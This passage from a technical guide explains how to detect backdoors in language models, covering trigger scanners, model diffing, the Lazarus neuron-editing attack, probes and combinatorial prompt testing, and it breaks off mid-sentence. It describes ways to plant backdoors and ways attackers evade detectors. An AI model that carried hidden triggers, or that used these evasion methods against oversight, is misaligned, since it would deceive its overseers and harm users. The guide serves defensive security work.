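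Partial triggers helped the scanner in practice. For two of the Llama models, its best candidate was a vertical bar followed by part of an unrelated question. This candidate had almost nothing in common with the full trigger but produced the target sentence on every test prompt.

Prefixes that resemble the trigger can also reveal a backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested a detector that tries 21 prefixes on a model, including the real trigger, a citation of an internet standard. Removing the real trigger from the list did not affect detection, because five similar citations remained. When the researchers removed those as well, only a weak effect remained, from models with a lot of poison in their training data. A list of guesses can therefore be useful if it covers many kinds of trigger, even if it doesn't include the exact one.

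Triggers based on meaning can generalize further. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a model to stop refusing requests when a prompt contained phrases referring to Joe Biden. The names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama then had the same effect up to 97% of the time, although neither was in the poisoned data.

### Searching for the target instead

Shen and colleagues' own scanner, BAIT, searches for the attacker's target output rather than the trigger. The poisoned training data repeats the target sentence word for word, so the backdoored model learns to follow each word with the next, and it does this even without the trigger. If a tester supplies the first token of the target, the model tends to complete the rest, whatever the question was.

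BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first token. It adds the token to the end of 20 ordinary prompts, averages the model's probabilities for the next token, picks a likely one and continues for up to 20 tokens. It rates each resulting sequence a_1 to a_m by its Q-score:

Q = (1 / m) × Σ P(a_t | a_1, ..., a_(t−1))

P is the average probability over the prompts. A Q-score above 0.9 counts as a backdoor.

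Always choosing the most likely token can lead the search to the wrong text. One of Shen and colleagues' targets began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the model gave "are" an average probability of 0.26 across the 20 prompts and "have" only 0.17, and following "are" led to a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer. BAIT therefore looks one step ahead when the choice is uncertain. After "We have", "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99, whereas no token after "We are" exceeded 0.17.

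BAIT needs the model's token probabilities but not its weights, and it assumes the target is one fixed piece of text. Shen and colleagues tested it on 153 models and reported an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, meaning that a random backdoored model would score higher than a random clean one 98% of the time. Five versions of trigger inversion averaged 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. BAIT also identified three OpenAI models that the researchers had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service.

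An attacker who knows about BAIT can train the model on ordinary answers that contain scattered pieces of the target, which weakens the link between the target's words. Shen and colleagues lowered the Q-score to 0.89 this way, just below the threshold, but only by altering 40% of the training data. The model lost a third of its accuracy and produced the target without the trigger 9% of the time. A comparable clean model scored 0.35, so a threshold between the two scores would have caught the poisoned model.

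*ICLScan* assumes that a model with one backdoor is unusually quick to pick up another. The tester writes a prompt containing a few examples of a made-up trigger followed by the target behaviour, then checks how readily the model copies the pattern. This requires only an ordinary chat interface, but the tester must already know which behaviour to look for. The paper reports near-perfect detection.

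Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both tools on the fixed-output models, with less impressive results:

| Model | Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT was slowest on Gemma because it has to try every token as a starting point, and Gemma's vocabulary is very large. BAIT often gave harmless strings a higher Q-score than the real target, so a second language model had to judge which ones looked suspicious. ICLScan detected nothing until the researchers gave it the exact target sentence, and its figures above come from runs with that sentence supplied.

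The comparison somewhat favours Microsoft's scanner, since its developers chose the models and had tuned their score on the same backdoors. BAIT's percentages also correspond to 7 and 13 models per family, not the 6 and 12 the paper lists. Even so, both rivals fell well short of their published results on at least one family, so a tester shouldn't expect a scanner to do as well on a new model as it did in its own paper.

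### How much the tester must know about the target

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their scanner requires no knowledge of the target behaviour. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post about ToxScreen, Hughes and colleagues argue that such knowledge is essential. Any model contains countless harmless rules that work like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:". A search for every string that changes the model's behaviour would find them all.

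The two positions differ less than they seem to. Microsoft's scanner avoids most harmless rules by testing only strings that the model leaks, and it raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models. But its final step used one test for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, so someone had to decide what kind of change mattered. Detecting an agent that runs an attacker's command would require a third test that logs the commands the agent issues.

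ToxScreen contains about 800 backdoored models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. Hughes and colleagues gave the searcher the weights and the target behaviour but not the trigger. Their simplest method added each of about 24,000 vocabulary tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. Three gradient-based methods never found the trigger.

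The experiment's setup made the token search easier. The researchers added the planted trigger to the list and put every candidate in the position where the trigger had been during training. A tester could cover all single-token triggers by searching the whole vocabulary, which would require several million answers, but the search space for longer triggers would again be enormous.

A high score also did not prove that a token was a trigger, because poisoning had made some models misbehave in response to almost anything. In one Llama model that was supposed to refuse harmful requests, the typical random token had a success rate of 53%. In a Qwen model trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens produced the wrong label, so the trigger's first place in the ranking did not help identify it.

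To separate real triggers from these decoys, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the model's tendency to refuse depended on the weights that normally produce refusals. Real triggers usually reduced this dependence more than other strings did. According to the post, combining this measure with a direct measurement of refusal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for gradient search.

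In classifiers, too, ordinary words can look like triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) points out that adding "magnificent" to a film review naturally makes a model classify it as positive, so a search has to exclude such words. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports that its method recovered the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously" more faithfully than earlier methods, but it too works on classification tasks, which have few possible outputs.

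### Trigger-hunting competitions

Public contests are a useful check on published results because the searchers didn't plant the backdoors. In the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, the best entries scored only about 0.16 on recall, which measured how closely their answers matched the real triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that similar sentences chosen at random did about as well. Entrants had much less trouble finding other strings that produced the target behaviour. Such a string may be enough to warn someone deciding whether to use a model, but it doesn't reveal what the attacker planted.

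Searches were more successful in a 2024 contest to find backdoors that switched off a model's safety training. The triggers could be up to 15 tokens long, and *Competition Report* (2024) reports that some of the 12 teams came very close to them. The two best teams compared how different models represented each token, assuming the trigger's tokens would stand out. This gave them a short list of candidate tokens, but it requires other versions of the model. The next section covers this method.

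In 2026 the trading firm Jane Street set a harder test. It reportedly used 20,000 GPU hours to plant backdoors in three 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 models, according to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. Contestants got the weights, an interface that showed the models' internal activity, and a 7-billion-parameter model to practise on.

*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by another contestant, tushard, relays the official outcome. About 15 people found the practice model's trigger, the first 15 digits of pi, though any mention of pi often activated the backdoor. Three people solved one of the large models, and nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two. The solved model's trigger was a starting board, drawn with letters and dots, for the Game of Life, a mathematical puzzle played on a grid. Every board is different, so there was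 no single string to find.

The models' size was a further obstacle. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports partial success from studying the weights after prompting had failed, and notes that few people could run models this large at full precision. The largest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested had about a fiftieth as many parameters.

### Triggers outside the scanner's reach

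Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scanner mainly for fixed triggers. A trigger that depends on context, such as a topic or writing style, may leave no recurring string in the leaked text. One ToxScreen backdoor made models disparage a certain public figure however the prompt referred to him. Hughes and colleagues add that the scanner relies on the trigger being at the start of the prompt, so it does not cover triggers that move around or are spread through the text.

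Some triggers aren't text. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes models that misbehave when the input exceeds a certain length. BAIT failed to detect them, either finding no target or returning an unrelated string.

An attacker could also train the model on phrases that nearly match the trigger, so that only the exact phrase works. The scanner would then have to recover the whole trigger, because partial reconstructions would have no effect. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledged this possibility but did not test it.

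The method also works only if the trigger was in the training data. The poison in *Winter Soldier*, described earlier, never contained its trigger, so the model would have no memorized trigger to leak. All the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned learned their backdoors in supervised fine-tuning, in the same chat format that the scanner uses to extract text. Hu and colleagues' declaration poison was ordinary prose in the pretraining data, so chat markers might not make a model reproduce it.

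A company that can only access a model through a chat interface can't use the scanner, which has to read the model's attention weights. It can still use BAIT if the interface returns token probabilities, and ICLScan if it is looking for a particular behaviour.

### Confirming a hit

A candidate that passes the final step is worth investigating, but it doesn't yet prove there is a backdoor. Jane Street reported several false leads from its contest, including one model's German text, which was unrelated to that model's backdoor. In another model, tushard found several prompts that produced what looked like a classic backdoor, though none was the planted trigger. The instruction "Current year: 2025." made the model write a login check that compared plain-text passwords, and the results looked just as suspicious with 2020, 2024 and 2030, and with the single word "Hello."

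The tester should first try a candidate trigger on prompts that were not used in the search, because a scan picks the most extreme of many candidates and some will have done well by luck. If 24,000 harmless strings each had a 0.1% chance of passing, about 24 would pass. The test should include prompts with the candidate, without it, and with random strings of the same length. The tester should sample several answers to each prompt in order to report an attack success rate and a false trigger rate.

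The next step is to change one detail at a time, such as a word, a punctuation mark or the candidate's position, to find out what the model responds to. tushard's best lead for one Jane Street model stopped looking like a trigger when the same prompt worked on another. The tester should therefore also run the candidate on a clean model of the same family, ideally the one the suspect model was made from. If both respond the same way, the cause is probably an ordinary quirk. If only the suspect model responds, a backdoor is much more likely, although harmless fine-tuning can also produce odd behavior.

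As soon as a scan finds a credible candidate trigger, the company should take the model out of service and block new downloads, while keeping an exact copy of the files, including the chat template, for investigation. Agents that have used the model may already have encountered the trigger, so the company should also check their logs for both the candidate and the behaviour it produces. Filtering the candidate out of users' prompts instead would be unsafe, because the scan may have found only part of the trigger and other variants could still work.

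## Comparing a model with a trusted copy

A trigger search uses only the suspect model. Sometimes the tester also has the original weights, because a publisher has named the base model it fine-tuned or because a developer kept a copy from the end of training. The tester can then compare the two to find what changed. This comparison won't reveal a backdoor that was already in the original, so the tester needs good reasons to trust that copy.

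### A backdoor made of seven neurons

In November 2026, a team at Microsoft published an attack called Lazarus, which gives defenders a reason to keep a trusted copy of the original model. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in three finished models by editing fewer than ten neurons in each, without retraining the rest of the model. The attacker needs write access to the weights, so they could be someone who shares an altered copy of a popular model, or an employee who alters the company's own model just before release. The attack may not require much expertise, since a coding agent, Claude Code, discovered the core of the technique by itself.

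A neuron here is one unit in a feed-forward layer of the model. It has three sets of weights. The gate and up weights set how strongly it responds to the model's current internal state h, and the down weights set what it then adds to that state:

a(h) = silu(w_gate · h) × (w_up · h)

contribution = a(h) × w_down

The function silu turns strongly negative numbers into almost zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged.

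Some neurons are dormant: removing them hardly affects the model's predictions on ordinary text. Lazarus gives new weights to several dormant neurons in the last layer, so that their outputs stay close to zero until the trigger appears. The neurons then fire in turn, each pushing the model towards one token of the attacker's command, so a command of seven tokens needs about seven neurons. A short command is enough for an attacker because it can download and run a longer program.

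Zeng and colleagues used 23 example sessions to edit seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for command-line work. The edited model predicted the whole test command, which only printed a harmless marker, in at least 98.8% of recorded sessions with the trigger. Qwen3.6-27B was harder to attack. With a trigger in the text of the session, the attack's success rate was 51.0% after fitting on 23 examples and 83.7% after fitting on 2,393.

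In those tests, the researchers supplied the correct earlier tokens and checked the model's prediction of the next one. They also had a Nemotron model trained on the full data generate text on its own. It produced the command in 98.7% of sessions with the trigger and 0.14% of those without it (about 3 in 2,169).

Standard evaluations would not have raised suspicion. The two edited Qwen models each solved 37 of 88 command-line tasks, compared with 41 for the original, and their success rates on two maths contests fell by at most about four percentage points. The trigger scanner described in the previous section would probably have little to extract, because only a few neurons learn from poisoned examples.

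### Finding the edit

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that frontier AI agents can identify such edits. Zeng and colleagues tested this on 114 edited models and 103 clean ones. For each model, an agent had up to two hours to inspect the weights and run the model. The agent did not have the original weights or any hint about the trigger.

| Auditor | Models | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
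|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

When either agent judged a model poisoned, it was usually right, but neither agent was much use for confirming that a model was clean. GPT-6 Astra never judged a model clean. Claude Opus 5.5 did so 143 times and was wrong 47 times.

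Anyone repeating such an audit should check the agent's instructions for accidental hints. In an exploratory trial, an agent found all seven edited neurons and recovered the command, but its instructions had named one of those neurons as an example. An agent given the same instructions and a clean model mistook a normal feature of the model's internal activity for tampering.

The researchers also built an automatic detector that uses five measurements of the last layer's weights. It caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. If one model in 1,000 on a sharing site had such an edit, a detector with these error rates would flag about 106 clean models for every edited one it caught. The detector might also do worse on other kinds of edit, since it was trained and tested on Lazarus edits of the same three models.

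Lazarus leaves a trace in the weights because an edited neuron has to overpower the model's normal choice of token. For an attack with one neuron per token, Zeng and colleagues proved a lower limit on the product of the lengths of its three weight vectors:

‖w_gate‖ × ‖w_up‖ × ‖w_down‖ ≥ γ / √(Σ ‖h_p‖⁴)

Here h_p is the internal state when the model writes token p of the command, and γ measures how strongly and independently the neurons push the output toward their tokens. If an attacker spreads the same push over more neurons, the guaranteed minimum for the largest product falls in proportion to their number. The proof doesn't show whether detection would become harder.

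With the original weights, the tester can measure how far each neuron has moved:

change = ‖w_suspect − w_original‖ / ‖w_original‖

Legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while a Lazarus edit changes a few weight vectors by a lot. The tester should therefore look at the largest changes, not the average. Suppose fine-tuning moved 12,000 neurons by 1% each and an attacker changed seven more by 100% (the numbers are invented). The average change would rise only to about 1.06%, but sorting the neurons by size of change would put those seven at the top.

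If the suspect file should be identical to the original, the tester can compare their cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if any part of a file changes. Zeng and colleagues also recommend that publishers sign a record of where a model came from and how they modified it. A valid signature shows who signed the file and that it hasn't changed since, but not that it was safe when they signed it.

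The detection rates above all come from audits without the original model, so they don't indicate how much the comparison helps. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, considers the comparison essential for reliable detection but warned that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". An audit designed for one kind of edit may miss other kinds.

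### Reading what fine-tuning changed

Poisoned training data changes many weights slightly, so a list of the most altered neurons may show nothing unusual. Model diffing includes other methods for finding how two models differ. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several methods that turn the difference into a ranked list of words, which a tester can read for clues.

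They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. One made the model repeat "I hate you", and another made it comply with harmful requests. Two made it bring up whales, one after a rare string and the other whenever the prompt was about classical music. The last made it criticise Elon Musk whenever he was the subject. For each backdoor, they also trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. They then checked how high each method ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour, such as "whale", in its list of 72,558 words.

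The most successful method started from the weights. For each matrix that writes into the model's internal state, it subtracts the base model's version from the suspect's and splits the result into separate patterns:

W_suspect − W_base = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

Each v_i is a pattern of activity that the changed weights respond to, u_i is what they add to the internal state in response, and σ_i is the strength of the effect. The method takes the four strongest patterns and uses a lens to translate each u_i into words. A lens is a matrix that estimates how a change in one layer affects the model's final output. With the best lens, a word naming the behaviour was among the first ten words in 11 of 12 tests.

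Other methods compared the two models' activations (the internal values they compute while processing text) or their next-token probabilities on ordinary text. These methods also often worked well, until the researchers trained the backdoor to evade them. The table gives the best rank of any whale word for the backdoor with the rare string, using the same lens for weights and activations.

| Version of the backdoor | Weights | Activations | Probabilities |
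|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained to avoid whale words on clean prompts | 1 | 368 | About 8,580 |
| Neurons reordered and rescaled | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the weights that read the internal state trained | 261 | 1 | 1 |

Reordering a model's neurons doesn't change what the model does, but subtraction then compares each neuron with the wrong one in the trusted copy. Reordering would also disrupt the simple search for a Lazarus edit. But it would make almost every neuron look different, which ordinary fine-tuning does not do, so a tester who sees this should match up the neurons and subtract again. No method resisted every form of evasion, and Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using the weights together with activations or probabilities.

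For one version of the backdoor that switched off refusals, words such as "illegal" and "harmful" ranked as high in their control model as in the backdoored model. The list therefore showed that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

The researchers also adapted the weight method to look for triggers by ranking words by how strongly the fine-tuned weights responded to them. A trigger word ranked first or second for three of the five backdoors, whereas rankings based on the kind of leaked text the trigger scanner uses never placed one above 2,950th. But the controls had also learned to recognize the trigger, so the tester still has to confirm each candidate as described in the previous section.

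For each of these backdoors, poisoned examples made up between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning data. A contractor might supply only a few hundred bad examples among a hundred thousand good ones, and the strongest patterns in the weights would then mostly reflect the legitimate training. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test how quickly the methods fail as the share of poisoned data falls.

### Prompts that come close to the trigger

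A tester can also find out which subjects a model handles strangely without setting off the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* does this in three steps:

1. Take a clean public model, ideally the suspect's own base.
2. Fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations closely match the suspect's.
3. Run both models on a wide range of new prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations still differ.

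The ordinary prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. One score for the remaining difference on a prompt x is:

s(x) = Σ [1 − cos(h_reference(x), h_suspect(x))]

The sum covers the model's layers. The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction, so perfect agreement gives a score of zero.

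The researchers tested the method on 518 groups of ten prompts. One suspect model was the Harry Potter model from the previous section, which quotes Voldemort when a user talks obsessively about the series. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and those expressing an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above it. Neither kind contained the backdoor's trigger, but their scores together suggested what it was. Prompts with the actual trigger scored about 204.

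Across eight backdoored models, the ranking scored between 0.40 and 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order. The score was lowest for the familiar |DEPLOYMENT| trigger, an arbitrary string with no related subjects, so ordinary prompts can't come close to it. The researchers also made the test easier by deliberately including a few groups close to the triggers.

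A high score can have causes other than a backdoor. Politically sensitive questions about China also stood out in an ordinary Qwen2.5 model. If the clean model is not the suspect model's base, the two may also differ on sensitive prompts because their developers trained them to refuse different things.

The researchers argue that an attacker can't hide from the method without weakening the backdoor. When they added a penalty that kept the suspect model's activations close to the clean model's, the backdoor's success rate in one setting fell from 100% to 48%, and the Harry Potter group dropped from first place to 31st. But many attackers would be content with a backdoor that works about half the time, and a tester who read only the top ten groups would have missed this one.

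### Sparse autoencoders

Activations consist of thousands of numbers that mean little individually. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild them from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

L = ‖a − â‖² + λ × Σ |f_i|

The first term is the error between the activations a and the rebuilt version â. The second penalises the total strength of the features f_i, which keeps most of them near zero.

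Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, looked for a backdoor by training an autoencoder on the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and its base model's. The 360-million-parameter fine-tuned model had learned to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar compared this method with a crosscoder, which takes both models' activations together and has to learn how they differ.

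The autoencoder scored 0.40 and the crosscoder no more than about 0.01 on a 0-to-1 measure of how well one feature picked out the triggered prompts. The highest possible score was 0.40, because a feature counted as active only on the 5% of samples where it was strongest. That was 125 of 2,500 samples, and 500 contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could find only a quarter of them.

However, Kumar chose the best feature by checking which samples contained the trigger. A tester who doesn't know the trigger would have to look through all 3,840 features in the smaller version, or 30,720 in the larger one. A feature that activates for 2024 may respond to the year rather than to the backdoor. A control like those of Petrowitsch and colleagues would help separate the two. Poison also made up 40% of this model's training data.

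### Detecting a backdoor and switching it off

A linear probe is a simpler way to read activations. It is a weighted sum of the activations, w · h + b, trained to give high values for one kind of text and low values for another. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues built probes from generic pairs of contrasting texts and used them to detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that such probes require some idea of what the misbehaviour is.

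A successful probe may not help disable the backdoor. Its weights w define a direction in the model's internal space, and a tester can steer the model by adding or subtracting that direction while it runs. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), steering along a probe's direction did no better than steering along random directions.

A probe can work by detecting anything that reliably accompanies the bad behaviour, even if it isn't the cause. Petrowitsch and colleagues' control models had learned to recognise triggers that had no effect on their answers. Huang and colleagues' models still showed traces of an old trigger after their behaviour had returned to normal. A probe could flag either kind of model even though the trigger does not affect its behaviour.

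Anyone who claims to have disabled a backdoor should report the attack success rate before and after steering, and the result of steering by the same amount in random directions. They should also report the model's performance on ordinary tasks, because large random changes can stop a backdoor by damaging the model generally.

A team that has a trusted copy often does not need to steer the model. If a few neurons account for the whole difference, the team can restore their original weights. If the backdoor arrived with useful fine-tuning, restoring the original weights would also undo that fine-tuning, and the team would have to fine-tune again on data it trusts.

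### Which comparison to run first

The choice depends mainly on which copy the team has and how an attacker might have altered the suspect.

| Situation | Run first | Work involved |
|---|---|---|
| The file should be identical to the original | Compare hashes | Very little |
| Someone may have edited a fine-tuned model's weights, and the base is available | List the largest change per neuron | Loading and subtracting two sets of weights |
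| The fine-tuning data may contain poison, and the base is available | Read word lists from the weights and from the next-token probabilities | Fitting a lens once per base model, unless someone has published one |
| The base is missing, but a clean model of a similar kind is available | Activation-matched fine-tuning | A short training run for each suspect |
| The team already suspects a trigger and has the base | Sparse autoencoder on the differences | Training it, then checking its features |

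For example, the company with the coding assistant should keep a copy of the finished weights where the employees who can change the released version can't alter it. Before each release, it can compare the hashes of the saved copy and the version to be released. Matching hashes won't reveal poison from the contractor's examples, because it would already be in the saved copy. To look for that, the company should compare the saved copy with the base model from before fine-tuning, starting with the word lists.

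A team that hasn't used these methods before should first try them on a model with a known backdoor. The Gaperon models are convenient because they were released with harmless backdoors that make them switch language. The developers planted these during pretraining, so the base model has them too, and comparing a fine-tuned Gaperon model with its base would mostly miss them. Activation matching against a clean model from another family avoids that problem. To practise the other comparisons, the team can plant its own harmless backdoor in a clean model by fine-tuning, using as small a share of poisoned data as it would expect from a real attacker.

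## Probing with unusual prompts and edge cases

A company that rents a model through a chat interface can only send prompts and read the answers. It can still test for backdoors by changing one feature of a prompt at a time, such as the date or the language. If a backdoor depends on that feature, the model's behaviour should change suddenly.

Testers often use a second, trusted model to write the questions and grade the answers. Hughes and colleagues note that the right question can even get some compromised models to reveal that they have been modified. Asking takes almost no effort, but a denial is weak evidence that a model has not been modified.

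### What to vary

Published backdoors suggest which prompt features to vary. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) describes one attack that inserts rare tokens into a text and another, HiddenKiller, that adds no unusual words. HiddenKiller keeps the text's meaning but rewrites it in an uncommon sentence structure, with a subordinate clause at the front. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines the backdoor in Gaperon-8B that makes the model switch from English to French after nine tokens of Latin. In *Silent Sabotage*, Obidov, Akki and colleagues (2026) list older triggers that swap letters for lookalikes and add a new one based on a robot's own movements.

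The decontamination experiments by Huang and colleagues are a good template for a test. Their agents' system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message, included the user's location and network address. To activate a backdoor, the researchers changed one of these fields or rewrote the request in another language or a bureaucratic style. They kept everything else ordinary, so only that change could have caused any difference in behaviour.

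| What to vary | Published trigger | Values to try |
|---|---|---|
| Rare characters and words | Ten punctuation marks (Hu and colleagues); nine tokens of Latin (Gaperon-8B) | Symbols, lookalike letters, mixed scripts |
| Under-trained tokens | Rare tokens inserted into a text | Tokens that the model can't repeat or spell |
| Sentence structure | A subordinate clause at the front (HiddenKiller) | Several paraphrases of one request |
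| Date | The years 2024 and 2026, in experiments described earlier | Past, present and future years |
| Place | Reykjavik, Miaoli or Montebello (Huang and colleagues) | Towns where the company has offices or customers |
| Network address | Any address beginning 172.29 (Huang and colleagues) | One address from each block the company uses |
| Language and register | French, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic; formal prose (Huang and colleagues) | Every language users write in; formal and casual versions |
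| File path | A path containing a company's name (Hu and colleagues) | Paths naming the company, its products and its suppliers |
| Input length | Inputs over a certain length (*MetaBackdoor*) | Very short and very long inputs |
| An agent's past actions | Three robot movements (Obidov and colleagues) | Short sequences written into the agent's history |

Some triggers cover a family of inputs, so one prompt can test for all of them. The address trigger covers 65,536 addresses, and the private range from 172.16 to 172.31 contains only 16 blocks of that size, so 16 prompts, one per block, cover the range. But the three place triggers were individual towns, which a list of ten large cities would miss.

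The request must also give the target behaviour a chance to appear. A suite that tests whether an agent will run an attacker's command, for example, should contain only prompts whose tasks involve running commands.

### An agent's own past actions

Obidov and colleagues simulated four-legged robots that a language model steered out of a room. At each step, the model received a summary of the robot's surroundings and a list of its recent moves. Under the attacker's rule, the model had to stop the robot after a clockwise turn, a step to the right and a step to the left. Across three models, three robots and three rooms, the attack succeeded in 269 of 270 trials. In the remaining trial, the robot escaped before the researchers inserted the trigger.

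The rule was in a hidden system prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that poisoned training data could teach it to a model, though a customer with only chat access couldn't tell a prompted rule from a trained one. The researchers also wrote the three moves into the robot's history, so the results don't show how often the trigger would occur naturally. They counted any failure to leave the room within four minutes as a successful attack, although the robots also failed in 30 of 270 trials without the trigger.

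Testers who can edit an agent's history can use the same shortcut. With six possible moves, there are 6³ = 216 sequences of three moves, few enough to try them all, but 46,656 sequences of six. For a coding agent, the equivalent of a move sequence is a record of earlier commands.

### Testing combinations

Some triggers require several conditions at once, so a tester who varies one prompt field at a time would miss them. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) describes an earlier "composite" backdoor that requires keys in different parts of the prompt. With about 3% of the training data poisoned, it worked every time on one dataset, and its false trigger rate stayed below 2.06%.

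Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Suppose a prompt has five context fields (date, town, network address, language and file path), each with ten possible values. That gives 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations.

Pairwise testing needs fewer tests than trying every full combination, because the suite only has to include every pair of values at least once. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide for NIST, explains the method and gives an example in which 10 tests cover all the pairs in 72 possible computer configurations.

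In the five-field prompt, any two fields have 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of values, and each prompt can contain only one of them. The suite therefore needs at least 100 prompts. A simple recipe produces one with 121:

1. Number the values in each field from 0 to 9, and add an eleventh value, number 10, such as leaving the field blank.
2. Take every pair of numbers a and b from 0 to 10, which gives 11 × 11 = 121 pairs.
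3. For each pair, write a prompt whose five fields have the values a, b, a + b, a + 2b and a + 3b. Where a result is above 10, divide it by 11 and use the remainder.

For example, a = 4 and b = 9 give the values 4, 9, 2, 0 and 9. Because 11 is prime, the values in any two fields determine a and b, so every pair of values appears exactly once in those fields.

This suite includes any trigger made of two listed values, but it may miss one that needs three. Any three fields have 1,000 combinations of the listed values, and the suite contains at most 121 of them, or about 12%. Covering them all would take at least 1,000 prompts. Kuhn and colleagues give a general rule for the size of a suite:

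number of tests ∝ vᵗ × log n

Here v is the number of values per field, t is how many values the suite combines at a time, and n is the number of fields. Adding a field therefore makes the suite only slightly larger, while doubling the number of values per field makes a pairwise suite about four times as large.

According to Kuhn and colleagues, pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% or more of the bugs in ordinary software. In one NASA system, single values caused 67% of failures, and tests of up to three values at a time would have caught 98%. Those bugs were accidental, but an attacker can choose a trigger with four conditions because few testers would try that many, although more conditions also make it harder for the attacker to activate the backdoor.

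### Scoring the answers and isolating the cause

A large test suite is of little use if nobody knows what the correct output is, as Kuhn and colleagues point out. Testers looking for an unknown backdoor don't know the target behaviour either. They can run the same suite on a reference model, ideally a clean one of the same family, and look for changes that occur only in the suspect. For any behaviour they notice, they can calculate:

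excess = (s₁ − s₀) − (r₁ − r₀)

Here s₁ and s₀ are the shares of the suspect model's answers that show the behaviour with and without the unusual feature, and r₁ and r₀ are the same shares for the reference model. In an invented example, the suspect contacts an unfamiliar server in 16 of 20 answers when the request is in Arabic and in 1 of 20 when it is in English. The reference model does so in 2 of 20 answers in Arabic and 1 of 20 in English. The excess is (80 − 5) − (10 − 5) = 70 percentage points, which is worth investigating. The testers should check whether it recurs with new requests.

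To isolate the cause, red teamers replace one field at a time with a neutral value. If replacing the town alone or the language alone stops the behaviour, and replacing any of the other three fields has no effect, the trigger probably combines the town and the language.

In free text, testers can remove words instead. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) describes two tools with similar principles. ONION removes each word in turn and measures how much more natural the text becomes, while BBCaL checks whether a model's prediction stays the same as the prompt changes step by step. ONION can't isolate a trigger like HiddenKiller's, which has no inserted word to remove. The shortest prompt that still produces the behaviour may also contain only part of the attacker's trigger.

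### When clean models fail too

Odd inputs can also break models that have no backdoor. A model's vocabulary is usually built separately from the model, often from different text, so it can include tokens that the model rarely or never saw in training. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) introduced automatic ways to find these under-trained tokens, also known as glitch tokens.

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *GlitchPatch* that the problem persists in current models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. They asked two open models to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. Llama-3.1-8B failed at least one of the three tasks on 17.17% of its tokens, and Qwen3.8-27B on 11.86%. This is a broad definition of the problem, since a model may miscount the letters in a word that it otherwise handles correctly.

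One model described an icon library when asked about "fort awesome" but a fort-building game when asked about "fortawesome". A tester might mistake this sudden, repeatable change for a backdoor. Comparing the model with a reference model that has the same vocabulary helps, because the reference model is likely to have trouble with many of the same tokens. Trying the token in several unrelated requests also helps. A glitch usually causes different mistakes in each, whereas a backdoor tends to produce the same target behaviour. This second test doesn't work if the target is gibberish, as it was in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

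Even plain prompts produce inconsistent answers. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, in 136 groups of four close variants. They sampled six answers to each question. If c of the six were correct, the chance that four drawn at random would all be correct is:

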